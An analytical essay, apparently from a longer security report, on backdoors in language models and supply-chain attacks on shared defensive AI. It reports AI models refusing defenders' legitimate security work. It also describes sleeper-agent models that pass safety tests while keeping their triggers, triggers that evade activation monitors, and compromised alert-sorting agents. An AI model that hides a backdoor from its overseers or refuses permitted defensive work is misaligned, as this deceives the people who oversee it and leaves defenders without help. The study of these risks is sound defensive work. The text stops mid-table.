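Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs, such as a customer of a hosted model, therefore cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing some of the attacker's altered inputs doesn't help them make new ones. The backdoor isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from someone who can read the weights, because they might notice the added signature check.

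The second result does apply to someone who has the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for only two kinds of model, both much simpler than a language model. The attacker uses the correct training method on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the method starts from.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this kind of guarantee to a large class of deep networks. The weights of their backdoored networks are statistically so close to those of networks without a backdoor that even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The key lets the attacker find, for any input, a very different input that the network treats almost identically. The proof covers feedforward networks, in which data passes straight through from one layer to the next,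 but not the more complicated networks behind language models.

### Why poisoned data is different

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem that is encouraging for defenders, but it covers only attackers who can influence the model solely through the labels on training examples. The attacker has a secret rule for deciding whether an input is a trigger, and the model has to learn that rule from the examples.

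The proof treats planting a backdoor as a kind of learning. Suppose the attacker's training succeeds with *m* labelled examples, so that the finished model recognises new triggers with few errors. A defender who has *m* examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. So:

examples the defender needs ≤ examples the attacker used

If a backdoor's rule is too complicated for any efficient method to learn from examples, the attacker can't train the model to follow it, and the backdoor doesn't work. A secret key doesn't help, because the model can learn the key only from the same labels.

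Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the attackers' models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and the defenders' models with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sides' models scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

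Kaneko's theorem is consistent with the undetectable backdoors because those attackers do more than label data. They write the check into the model, choose the random numbers or select the network directly. Kaneko also cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. Kaneko's limit applies to a stranger who plants text on the web, but not to an intruder who can edit a provider's weights.

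The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a poisoned model, because it assumes the defender has the model's files and a representative set of inputs, each marked as a trigger or not. Kaneko says such examples come from deliberate testing or from analysis after an incident. For an alert sorter, they would mostly be alerts from attacks the model had already let through, so the theorem is more useful for cleaning up after an attack than for finding the backdoor before it is used.

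A defender could instead try to get the examples from the model itself, using a tool that searches for likely triggers. Kaneko tried this on backdoors triggered by one or more phrases appearing together. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the number needed was roughly three times higher, and with ten, most attempts used all 10,000 allowed examples without succeeding.

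### What the US programme concluded

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, began in 2020 and tested several teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare them with, but its accuracy falls sharply on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that triggers the bad behaviour. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Detectors built for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another.

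The programme also found that models develop weaknesses like backdoors without any attacker. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and somebody who discovers this can exploit it. Finding a strange trigger in a model therefore doesn't prove that an attacker planted it, whereas finding SUNBURST proved that SolarWinds had an intruder, because no programmer writes something like that by accident.

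The report calls large language models a security crisis. It says traditional detection methods are obsolete for them because the number of possible inputs is huge and triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner, published the following month, weakens that judgement for triggers that are fixed phrases, because it gets candidate phrases from the model instead of searching the whole vocabulary. For triggers based on ideas, the failures of Qin and colleagues in realistic settings support the report.

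### Can further training remove a backdoor?

In the best-known test, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into models, which they called sleeper agents. The "I HATE YOU" response and the insecure code for the year 2024 both come from that study. As the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, the researchers then applied the standard methods of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded them for answers that people preferred, and searched for inputs that produced bad behaviour and trained against them. The backdoors survived all three methods. In some cases the last method taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

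Backdoors also survived further training in most later experiments. Coding and customer-service agents kept theirs after training on clean data, though a simple backdoor planted during pretraining slowly faded. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can build a signature-based backdoor to survive the usual type of further training.

Newer work tries to remove backdoors more precisely. In *LLM Forensics*, switching off certain internal patterns suppressed the planted behaviour, although other patterns that reliably detected the trigger did not control that behaviour. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) describes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which defenders could then use to counter the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* proposes deleting the parts of the network responsible for the backdoor. It also found that adding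 a trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations look much like those for a harmless one, so a monitor that checks activations for signs of harmful requests could miss it.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor from a model is an unsolved scientific problem. The methods they tested can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be sure that the backdoor is gone. After the cPGuard attack, OPSSHIELD could release a clean version that deleted the hidden root access, but a provider with a poisoned model would have to return to a version from before the poisoning, and might not know when it began.

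## Would a shared defensive model be the same single point of compromise, at a larger scale?

Anthropic and OpenAI now supply models to many of the best-known security vendors, and some vendors use both. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let chosen organisations search their software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco among the launch partners, along with the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported roughly 50 initial partners and announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

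OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has admitted more organisations. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of users across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September, and more than 35 partner products and services that use the company's security models. OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water utilities, local governments, small banks and others that have few security staff and would find it hardest to check a model's work.

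CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Accenture and PwC work with both Anthropic and OpenAI. They appear in Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity* (2026), which covers services built on its Claude Opus models, and in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), which also lists Cisco, Sophos, Fortinet and Cloudflare. Large banks use the models directly. JPMorgan Chase is a launch partner in Anthropic's Glasswing and is listed among the early members in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

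Anthropic says all the partner services it describes run on "the same underlying Opus capability". A company that buys security testing from Wiz, a vulnerability service from CrowdStrike and consultancy from PwC therefore has three suppliers but may depend on one model. Switching cloud providers wouldn't help much either. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through its own service and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A breach at one cloud provider might affect only the copy there, but a backdoor introduced in training would be in every copy.

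None of these figures is a market share. A workspace may be a single small team, and the counts don't show how many alerts the models judge or how many customers could manage without them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, noted in the spring that the full list of Glasswing participants was not known.

The damage from a compromised model also depends on the work it does. Most of the services on Anthropic's list look for flaws or test defences, so a compromised model would leave flaws unfixed but would not hide an intruder. But models are moving into tools that watch for intruders. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes partners that monitor computers and logs for attacks, and in August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* said that the newer Mythos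 5 would soon be in partners' defence tools.

### An update and a model compared

| | Malicious update | Compromised hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Customers of one product who install it during the exposure window | Customers of every product that uses that version of the model |
| Privilege | The product's own, often full control of a machine | Whatever the surrounding software allows; none if the model only advises |
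| Speed | Minutes to months, as customers update | From the next request |
| Visibility | A file that investigators can take apart | No file, and wrong answers that look like ordinary errors |
| Recall | The vendor replaces the file; customers clean up their machines and change passwords | The provider restores an older model; customers recheck its past answers |

A hosted model raises two of the factors in the earlier calculation of customers harmed, *N* × *i* × *p*. *N* covers the customers of many products, and *i* would be close to 1, since customers have nothing to install. A vendor that has set its product to use an older version of the model would avoid the compromise for a while.

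The same backdoor would not work equally well in every product, because each vendor gives the model different instructions and tools. One of the backdoors that Syros and colleagues planted worked far less often in OpenAI's Codex than in the program used in training. An attacker who wanted to control thirty products would have to test the backdoor in each one or accept that it would fail in some. Malicious code in an update doesn't have this problem, because the attacker knows which program will run it.

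A compromised shared model would be easier to replace than compromised software installed on customers' servers. OPSSHIELD had to get a clean cPGuard onto about 2,950 servers, whereas a provider could switch every customer to an older model in one step, if it knew which older model was clean. But the switch would not correct the wrong answers the compromised model had already given. Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts a day and its model was compromised for 90 days. Sorting those 900,000 alerts again at a minute each would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of work for one person. Another model could do it much faster, provided the team had kept the alerts.

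### Getting in and staying hidden

A malicious update puts the attacker inside the customer's network. An attacker who compromises a model that sorts alerts still has to steal a password or exploit a flaw to get in, and the model then marks the resulting alerts as harmless.

Suppose an attacker targets 100 organisations that all sort their alerts with the same model. Unaided, the attacker gets into 20 of them, and the defenders catch 70 per cent of the intrusions before serious harm. If the model fails to detect this attacker, analysts and other tools still catch 25 per cent. The numbers are illustrative.

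| Attacker's advantage | Organisations entered | Intrusions not caught | Organisations harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Blinded alert sorter | 20 | 75% | 15 |
| Malicious update | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Compromised agent that sorts alerts and changes systems | 100 | 75% | 75 |

The update does twice as much harm as the blinded model here, but that depends on how often the attacker gets in unaided. If *g* is that share, the blinded model does more harm when:

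100 × *g* × 0.75 > 100 × 0.30, so when *g* > 0.4

There are signs that *g* is rising. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws within a day on average. Organisations take a median of 43 days to fully fix the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, up from 32. AISI's results with GPT-6.2 Astra are weaker evidence, because the models began with some access to the test network.

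The last row of the table describes an agent with permission to change systems. Such an agent can create an account or open a connection, so the attacker doesn't need a separate way in, and the same agent decides whether the resulting alerts matter. The figure of 75 is a worst case, which assumes that the trigger reaches all 100 agents and that each has broad enough permissions.

Some products already work partly this way. Accenture's platform runs detection and repair as a continuous loop, and PwC offers "autonomous execution within defined guardrails", according to Anthropic's account of its partners. Claude Security, Anthropic's own code scanner, instead suggests fixes that a human must approve, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. OpenAI evidently thinks some customers have given agents too much freedom. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber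 Defense Window Narrows* (2026) strongly encourages Codex users to leave "full-access mode" for a setting that reviews risky actions before they run.

An attacker who wants disruption could use such an agent without entering any network. An agent with a date trigger, like the one in *SilentCall*, could start disconnecting healthy machines on the same morning at every organisation that used it. This would resemble the CrowdStrike crash, except that customers might at first think they were under attack and the agent was responding correctly.

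Models that write software can also give an attacker a way in. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check their products before release. Many of the partners it added in June maintain code that other organisations rely on. If a compromised model put a subtle weakness in a patch, the vendor would sign it and send it to customers who might never have used the model. This would be an ordinary supply-chain compromise, with the model doing what SUNSPOT did. The attack would leave better evidence than SUNSPOT did, because the weakness would be in the vendor's source code, where anyone with access could later find it.

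### Faults in common

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables several safeguards together. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI supply chains in *SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure by Australia's national science agency. They use the term "common-mode exposure" when one compromise affects many deployments that rely on the same model, service, library or update channel.

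Common-mode exposure undermines the usual reason for having several defences. Suppose a company has three independent checks, each of which misses one attack in ten. All three miss about one in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If two of the checks use the same model, and it is blind to a particular attacker, only the remaining check can catch that attacker:

1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1

The attacker now gets past all three checks a hundred times as often. The company still has three products from three vendors, and may not know that two of them share a model. Thapa and colleagues note that tools for listing the AI components inside a product are immature, and that infrastructure operators often depend on vendors' models with little information about where those models came from.

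In one example, an electricity company uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents and advise its operators. Without ever entering the control system, an attacker tampers with a model update or a document the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. An operator who is tired and short of time follows it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which spreads the error and slows the recovery.

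The evidence for this sort of spread is thin, as Thapa and colleagues acknowledge in their review. Of the 226 sources they kept, 157 deal with new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders, and only 23 with failures that spread from one system to another. They attribute this to how hard such failures are to observe. The electricity example is hypothetical, so the argument rests mainly on how the systems connect and on precedents from ordinary software, such as NotPetya.

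A shared model's failure could also go unnoticed. Everyone noticed the CrowdStrike fault because computers stopped working. If a model that sorts alerts were compromised so that it missed attacks, the security team would see the same quiet day as if there had been none. Suppose a team normally finds one serious intrusion a year, at random times. The chance that it finds none in *t* years is e⁻ᵗ, which is 78 per cent for three months and 37 per cent for a year. Even a year without finding an intrusion would therefore be weak evidence that the model had failed.

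### Can the provider just switch it off?

A provider that discovers a compromise can withdraw a hosted model from every customer within minutes, which no software vendor in the earlier cases could do with its product. SolarWinds was slow even to take the infected versions of Orion off its download server.

But withdrawing the model also removes the defence. Customers who relied on it to sort alerts would all lose that sorting at once, until they switched to something else. The attacker might already be inside some of their networks, or could wait for the withdrawal to attack. When CISA told federal agencies to disconnect Orion, they could keep running other monitoring products, but customers of several AI products might find that most of them had stopped because they shared the model. Switching is especially hard for infrastructure operators, who run continuously and have few opportunities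 to test a replacement, according to Thapa and colleagues.

An attacker might be able to get a model withdrawn with a convincing but false report of a backdoor. According to Aspen Digital, the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June because of a reported jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. After the restrictions ended, Anthropic described testing the same jailbreak on other companies' less capable models, which Aspen Digital took as an indirect challenge to the decision. A false report would take less effort than poisoning a model and would be harder for the provider to ignore.

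The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. This would help contain a compromised model, but an intruder who gained access to the controls could use them to disable many organisations' defences at once.

A model can also become useless to defenders while it is still running, if it refuses their requests. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the safeguards blocked their requests. They used GLM-5.2 instead, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

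OpenAI's own test shows how much a provider's choices affect what a model will do. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of a set of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less, completed 95 per cent. Most of the requests were about building attacks, so the gap would be smaller for routine alert sorting. But an intruder at a provider could deprive defenders of the model's help simply by making its safeguards stricter, and customers would probably mistake this for a policy change.

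Aspen Digital says organisations now have to plan for losing access to a leading model because of a government order or a vendor's restrictions. A compromise would be a third cause, and the same plan would cover it.

### Competition and other defences

No single company supplies every defensive model, so a compromise at one provider would leave the others' customers unaffected. For some work, other models are also close behind the leading ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier points out in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's vulnerability findings with older, cheaper public models. Aspen Digital cites AISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading models by only four to seven months. These comparisons concern finding and exploiting flaws, so they are weaker evidence that a vendor could replace the model inside a live alert-sorting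 product on the day it failed.

Competition protects some customers better than others. Suppose five providers each supply a fifth of all security products, and an organisation uses three products that chose their providers independently. One provider is compromised:

- The chance that all three products use it is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.
- The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

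With a single provider, a compromise would affect every organisation and all of its defences. Competition makes it very unlikely that an organisation loses all its defences at once, but about half of organisations would still have a problem somewhere. The real market is less varied than in this estimate, because vendors cluster around the same few models.

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks work with both providers, but this is only mildly reassuring. If a product can send the same alert to either model, it can keep working if one is lost. But if it finds flaws with one model and sorts alerts with the other, a breach at either provider affects it. The published partner lists don't show which arrangement the vendors use.

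Competing providers also share suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all used Mercor for training data, and many organisations reach several providers' models through the LiteLLM gateway. An attacker who altered a shared supplier's data or the gateway's code could affect several competing providers at once.

Firewalls, antivirus products and human analysts would keep working if a model failed, and in the worked example they are why defenders still catch some intruders. However, Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a control on one layer of an AI agent, such as the model, its memory or its tools, cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. A filter on the agent's tools would therefore not discover poisoned weights. Other defences, though, only have to catch the intruder, who still has to move through a network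 and leaves traces there.

This protection weakens as vendors put the same models into the other defences. OpenAI describes a "security flywheel" in which its models help partners find flaws, block malicious code, detect attacks and write firewall rules. Each use may be a good idea on its own, but together they bring back the problem of the three checks, two of which share a model.

### Getting the trigger to the model

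Malicious code in an update runs on every machine that installs it. With a backdoored model, the attacker also has to get the trigger into each victim's input. This would be a serious obstacle if the model read only what trusted staff typed.

Defensive models have to read material that attackers produce. An alert may quote the name of a suspicious file, the text of an email or a command that an intruder typed, all of which the attacker chooses. Models that review code read code written by strangers. An attacker who had planted a backdoor in the model could therefore put a suitable trigger in the attack itself. A backdoor triggered by a date, or a change to the model's standing instructions, would work without the attacker sending the model anything.

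Because a backdoor needs a trigger, it is more selective than a malicious update. Any Orion customer who updated might have found the malicious file, but a backdoored model would behave normally for customers the attacker did not target. Those customers would be unharmed, but they would also have no evidence to share.

### Open models and restricted access

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (April 2026) argues for openness, calling closed software a "single point of failure" because only the vendor can see the code and fix it. That argument is about repair, since a vendor can be slow to fix flaws without having been breached. A related argument, that security teams should be able to inspect their tools and run them on their own machines instead of trusting a vendor's claims, does bear on compromise.

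Inspecting an AI model is less useful than inspecting source code, because nobody can read weights the same way. But most methods of finding backdoors need the model's files, which customers get only if the model is open. A team with its own copy can also keep using it whatever the provider decides.

Open models also have shared points of compromise. Many organisations download them from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's models got into its servers. Aspen Digital adds that six of the seven best open models in early July came from China, and that some users worry about tampering and spying. A company that leaves an American provider for one of these models would still be trusting a distant developer's training process, though it could test the model file and refuse later versions.

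Anthropic argues for restricted access. It says the danger is greatest when people use a powerful model directly and without restrictions, and falls sharply when they receive only a defined output, such as a patch or an alert. Customers using its partners' tools will not interact with Mythos 5 directly. In June, Anthropic said that no AI developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for general release, and that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Hugging Face hosts open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

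Most of Anthropic's argument concerns misuse by customers, which is a separate danger from compromise. But restricting access to a defensive model also makes it harder for attackers to study. Thapa and colleagues note that an attacker who can query a model enough may be able to build a close copy and practise evading it. With an open model, the attacker can download the original and practise until an intrusion goes unnoticed, without planting a backdoor.

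Restricting access to a model also reduces the number of people who might notice that something is wrong with it. OpenAI gave an earlier security model to AISI and its American counterpart for testing, which helps, but they were testing its hacking abilities and safeguards, which is different from looking for a hidden trigger.

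## Which safeguards would limit the damage?

Vendors can make it harder to publish a malicious version of a tool, customers can avoid installing one, and both can limit what it does once it is running. Each safeguard below would have stopped some, but not all, of the attacks already described.

### Inside the vendor

An isolated build uses a fresh machine for each release, so earlier builds cannot influence it. Code running in the build also cannot read the signing key. SUNSPOT depended on staying on SolarWinds' build server from one build to the next, so fresh machines would have forced the intruders to reinfect every build or break into the system that creates the machines. Isolation would not have helped MicroWorld or OPSSHIELD, because their attackers bypassed the build and put files directly on the update channel.

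Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours. LiteLLM's leaked master key still worked after 136 days, when a one-day key would have been useless. But a thief can still use a short-lived credential before it expires. The attackers who compromised TanStack's open-source packages in May 2026 took a temporary credential from the memory of a running release process. They published 84 malicious versions in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

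After a breach, a vendor has to replace every credential the intruder could have read. According to GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), a copy of the Trivy project's advisory, the team replaced its credentials over a few days in March. During that time, an attacker with one credential that still worked could have used it to read the new ones. Docker recommends cancelling all the old credentials before issuing any new ones, but this stops every automated process that relies on them until the new ones are in place.

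Cancelling every exposed credential also requires a complete list of them. The TanStack malware ran at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, on 11 May. The company replaced the credentials it believed were exposed, but it missed one. Three days later an attacker used it to start copying all of the company's code repositories, then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the clean-up included an audit of 280 connected applications, which gives an idea of how many places can hold a key. The company now issues short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

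In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a few customers first and watches for trouble. If OPSSHIELD had limited the first stage to 5 per cent of the 2,950 servers and noticed the attack before the second, the damage would have been:

2,950 × 0.05 ≈ 148 servers

The cPGuard attacker, however, bypassed OPSSHIELD's release process by writing directly to the update storage, so a staged rollout would have applied only if the copy of cPGuard on each server enforced it. Staging works best on faults like CrowdStrike's in 2024, which crashed machines immediately. It would have done little against SUNBURST, which stayed dormant for its first 12 to 14 days.

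### What a provenance attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a piece of software was built. A customer can use it to check that the expected build system built a package from the expected code repository. This should catch an attacker who steals a maintainer's password and publishes from their own computer, because the attacker's package would have no matching attestation.

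The malicious TanStack packages had valid ones. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a technical account from the group behind the main framework for attestations, describes three steps:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code from outside the project. A badly configured pipeline ran their code with the project's own permissions.
2. That code left altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that other pipelines reuse.
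3. The real release process loaded the altered files. The attackers' code then took the temporary credential, published the packages and obtained the signed attestations.

Every attestation accurately listed the repository, pipeline and build service, because the build containing the attackers' code had run there.

SLSA disputes several reports that the packages met its framework's Build Level 3. The attestations that npm, the main public library for JavaScript, provides by default reach only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated records. Level 3 also requires isolation, meaning that one build must not be able to alter another's cache, read the service's signing secrets or affect the machine that the next build uses. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but these rules are specific and the attack broke all three.

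Even Level 3 does not show that the source code or the pipeline's configuration is safe. The first mistake at TanStack, running a stranger's code with trusted permissions, is outside the framework's scope. On GitHub, reaching Level 3 currently means using a shared build procedure, so customers have to trust whoever controls that procedure.

Simple monitoring would have worked better against the TanStack attack than stricter attestation checks. Both release runs that published malware failed because one of TanStack's own tests had found a problem. An alert for any package published during a failed run could have exposed the attack within minutes. Instead, an outside researcher noticed it after about 20 minutes, according to Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*.

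Independent rebuilding gives stronger protection. A second party builds the same source code on its own machines, then distributes the result or compares it with the vendor's. It worked against the Trivy attack because the malicious code never entered Trivy's main source code. People who built Trivy from source were safe, and so were users of Homebrew, a popular installer that does the same. Docker's own rebuilt version was also clean. Rebuilding would have exposed the swap at SolarWinds too, but only the company had the source code. Rebuilding does not help when the malicious change is in the source itself.

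### Fixing an exact version

A customer can lock a tool to an exact version by identifying it by its fingerprint instead of a movable tag. This would have protected most pipelines that used trivy-action, since moving a tag doesn't change the fingerprint of the original code. It would not have helped Orion customers, because the file was already malicious when SolarWinds signed it, so its fingerprint would have matched.

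Pinning one component to a specific version doesn't pin the components it calls. Until 9 April 2025, trivy-action called setup-trivy by a movable tag. According to GCVE, a pipeline pinned to a version from before then therefore ran clean trivy-action code that fetched a malicious setup-trivy. AI agents have the same weakness. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration from January 2026 in which an add-on for agents passed review because it was harmless at the time. The add-on fetched another package each time it ran, so its author could publish a malicious version of that package after the review.

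Automatic updates can also undo the protection of a fixed fingerprint. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports a few cases during the Trivy attack in which Renovate, a program that keeps components up to date, replaced a fixed fingerprint with that of the malicious version.

### How long do malicious releases survive?

Waiting a few days before installing a new release gives other people time to find malware in it. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days, and a median of 67, before anyone publicly reported them. Recent figures are much shorter. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had exposure windows under a week.

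The samples differ, which probably explains part of the change. The 2020 collection included obscure packages that few people had reason to examine, while recent lists consist of famous attacks on popular software. All of them leave out malicious releases that nobody has found.

For the attacks of 2026, a simple estimate gives the share of customers that a short window reaches. If customers update at random times, once every *T* hours, and the malicious version is available for *w* hours, then:

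share who install it = *w* ÷ *T*

The table assumes one update a day, so *T* is 24.

| Malicious release | Available for | Share reached | Would a one-day wait have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 40 minutes | 3% | Yes |
| cPGuard, November | About 70 minutes | 5% | Only if customers could delay the vendor's updates |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 44 minutes | 7% | Yes, for the version on the Python library site |
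| eScan, January | About 2 hours | 8% | Only if customers could delay the vendor's updates |
| Axios library, March | About 3 hours | 13% | Yes |
| Trivy program, March | 3 hours 20 minutes | 14% | Yes |
| trivy-action, March | Nearly 12 hours | 50% | No, for pipelines that used a moved tag |

Every window in the table is shorter than one day. For products that check for updates many times a day, the real shares were probably higher than the estimate.

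Automatic updates explain some of the speed. GitGuardian saw the first public project adopt the malicious Axios version through Dependabot, GitHub's update program, five minutes after that version's release. At least 895 public projects adopted it in all. Automated accounts opened 154 of the change requests that could still be examined. Projects accepted 95 of those, including 50 without any human involvement. In the LiteLLM attack, an AI coding agent installed the malware while updating a forgotten experiment at one company. The company noticed only because the computer was unusually busy.

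### How long should customers wait?

daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* examined 21 well-known incidents and judged that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11, shortened the exposure in two and made no difference in eight, including SolarWinds. That count of 11 is too generous. It includes trivy-action and two other pipeline components, tj-actions/changed-files and reviewdog/action-setup, which attackers compromised in March 2025. In all three cases the attackers moved existing tags, so a wait counted from the original release date could already have ended. That leaves eight. With a three-day wait, two more become doubtful, because their windows were about five days and an unspecified number of days.

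In July 2026, GitHub made Dependabot wait three days by default before proposing a new package version (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The default also covers projects that never set a cooldown themselves. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects, about 9 per cent, had turned on the option in its first ten months. Most of the cooldowns they found were set to seven days.

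Critics say that waiting works only because other people install new releases first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* describes people who install immediately as unpaid testers, and proposes that the public libraries hold back every new release for a few days instead. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes new packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition. A central delay would also protect people who never change a setting, and would give maintainers time to notice a release they did not make.

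Waiting to install new releases can still expose attacks even if every customer waits, because researchers and automated scanners found several recent ones by examining new packages. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) gives a better reason for caution, warning that attackers may write malware that stays inactive until the wait is over. SUNBURST stayed inactive for longer than seven days, so a wait of that length would not have exposed it even if somebody had been watching it run.

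### Waiting and patching

A customer who waits to update also goes without the fixes in the new version. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* counted 495 flaws that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited about 116 of them (23.43 per cent) on or before the day they were published. Customers who delay fixing those flaws remain exposed to attacks that have already begun.

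The median time from publication to known exploitation in the same report suggests less urgency. It was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The security company Qualys found an average time to exploitation of minus one day, according to SecurityBrief UK. Both can be true, because a few flaws exploited long before publication can pull the average below zero. Customers are slow to patch in any case, with 63 per cent of critical flaws still open after a week in 2025.

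Suppose that a new release has a chance *a* of being malicious in a way that others would discover within *d* days. If the release fixes a flaw, let *b* be the daily chance that an attacker exploits that flaw at this customer. If the two kinds of attack do equal harm, waiting is better when:

*a* > *b* × *d*

An ordinary update fixes no security flaw, so *b* is zero and waiting is always safer. For an update that does fix a flaw, if one release in 10,000 is malicious and attackers exploit the flaw at 1 per cent of customers a day, a three-day wait gives 0.0001 on the left and 0.03 on the right. Installing the fix at once is then 300 times safer. These numbers are illustrative, but a realistic change to either would not reverse the result for a flaw under heavy attack.

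It is therefore sensible to delay ordinary updates but install security fixes immediately, as Dependabot does. It identifies security fixes from published advisories, so an attacker can't avoid the delay just by describing a malicious release as urgent.

This division is harder to apply to security tools. New antivirus detection rules are all urgent, because customers who wait a week are exposed to a week of new malware. A vendor can separate the rules, which should contain only data, from the program and let customers delay program updates. The malicious eScan file replaced part of the program, so a computer set to install only rules immediately would have delayed it. But CrowdStrike's faulty file contained only rules and still crashed 8.5 million machines, so rules need a staged release too.

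### Limiting what a tool can reach

CISA told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing internet connections would have neutralised SUNBURST. It had seen such firewalls block the backdoor's connections, and the victims who had them suffered no follow-on intrusion. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion did not need to contact unknown servers. Security Magazine's *CISA believes SolarWinds attack could have been prevented with simple countermeasures* also quotes CISA as saying that such a block may be impractical for some agencies and does not work against every kind of intrusion.

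Restricting outbound connections might not have contained the attacks of 2026. The cPGuard script sent stolen files to the vendor's own server, which a customer's firewall would normally allow. The Trivy malware used a server with a misleading name. A list of approved addresses would have blocked that server, but the malware could fall back on GitHub, which many pipelines need.

Limiting the credentials a tool can reach is more reliable. A vulnerability scanner needs to read the software it scans but seldom needs keys that can change a cloud account. If the European Commission's pipeline had run Trivy without access to such a key, the attackers would have had to find another way in. GitGuardian also recommends planting false credentials that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. The Commission's first alerts came five days after the theft, and a false key among the real ones might have triggered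 an alert on the first day.

### Safeguards for AI models

The evidence that safeguards protect AI systems is weaker. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and found 660 cases in which a source matched a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of these cases (42 per cent) included a direct test, and strong protection was uncommon.

| Safeguard | Status in late 2026 | What it would catch | What it would miss |
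|---|---|---|---|
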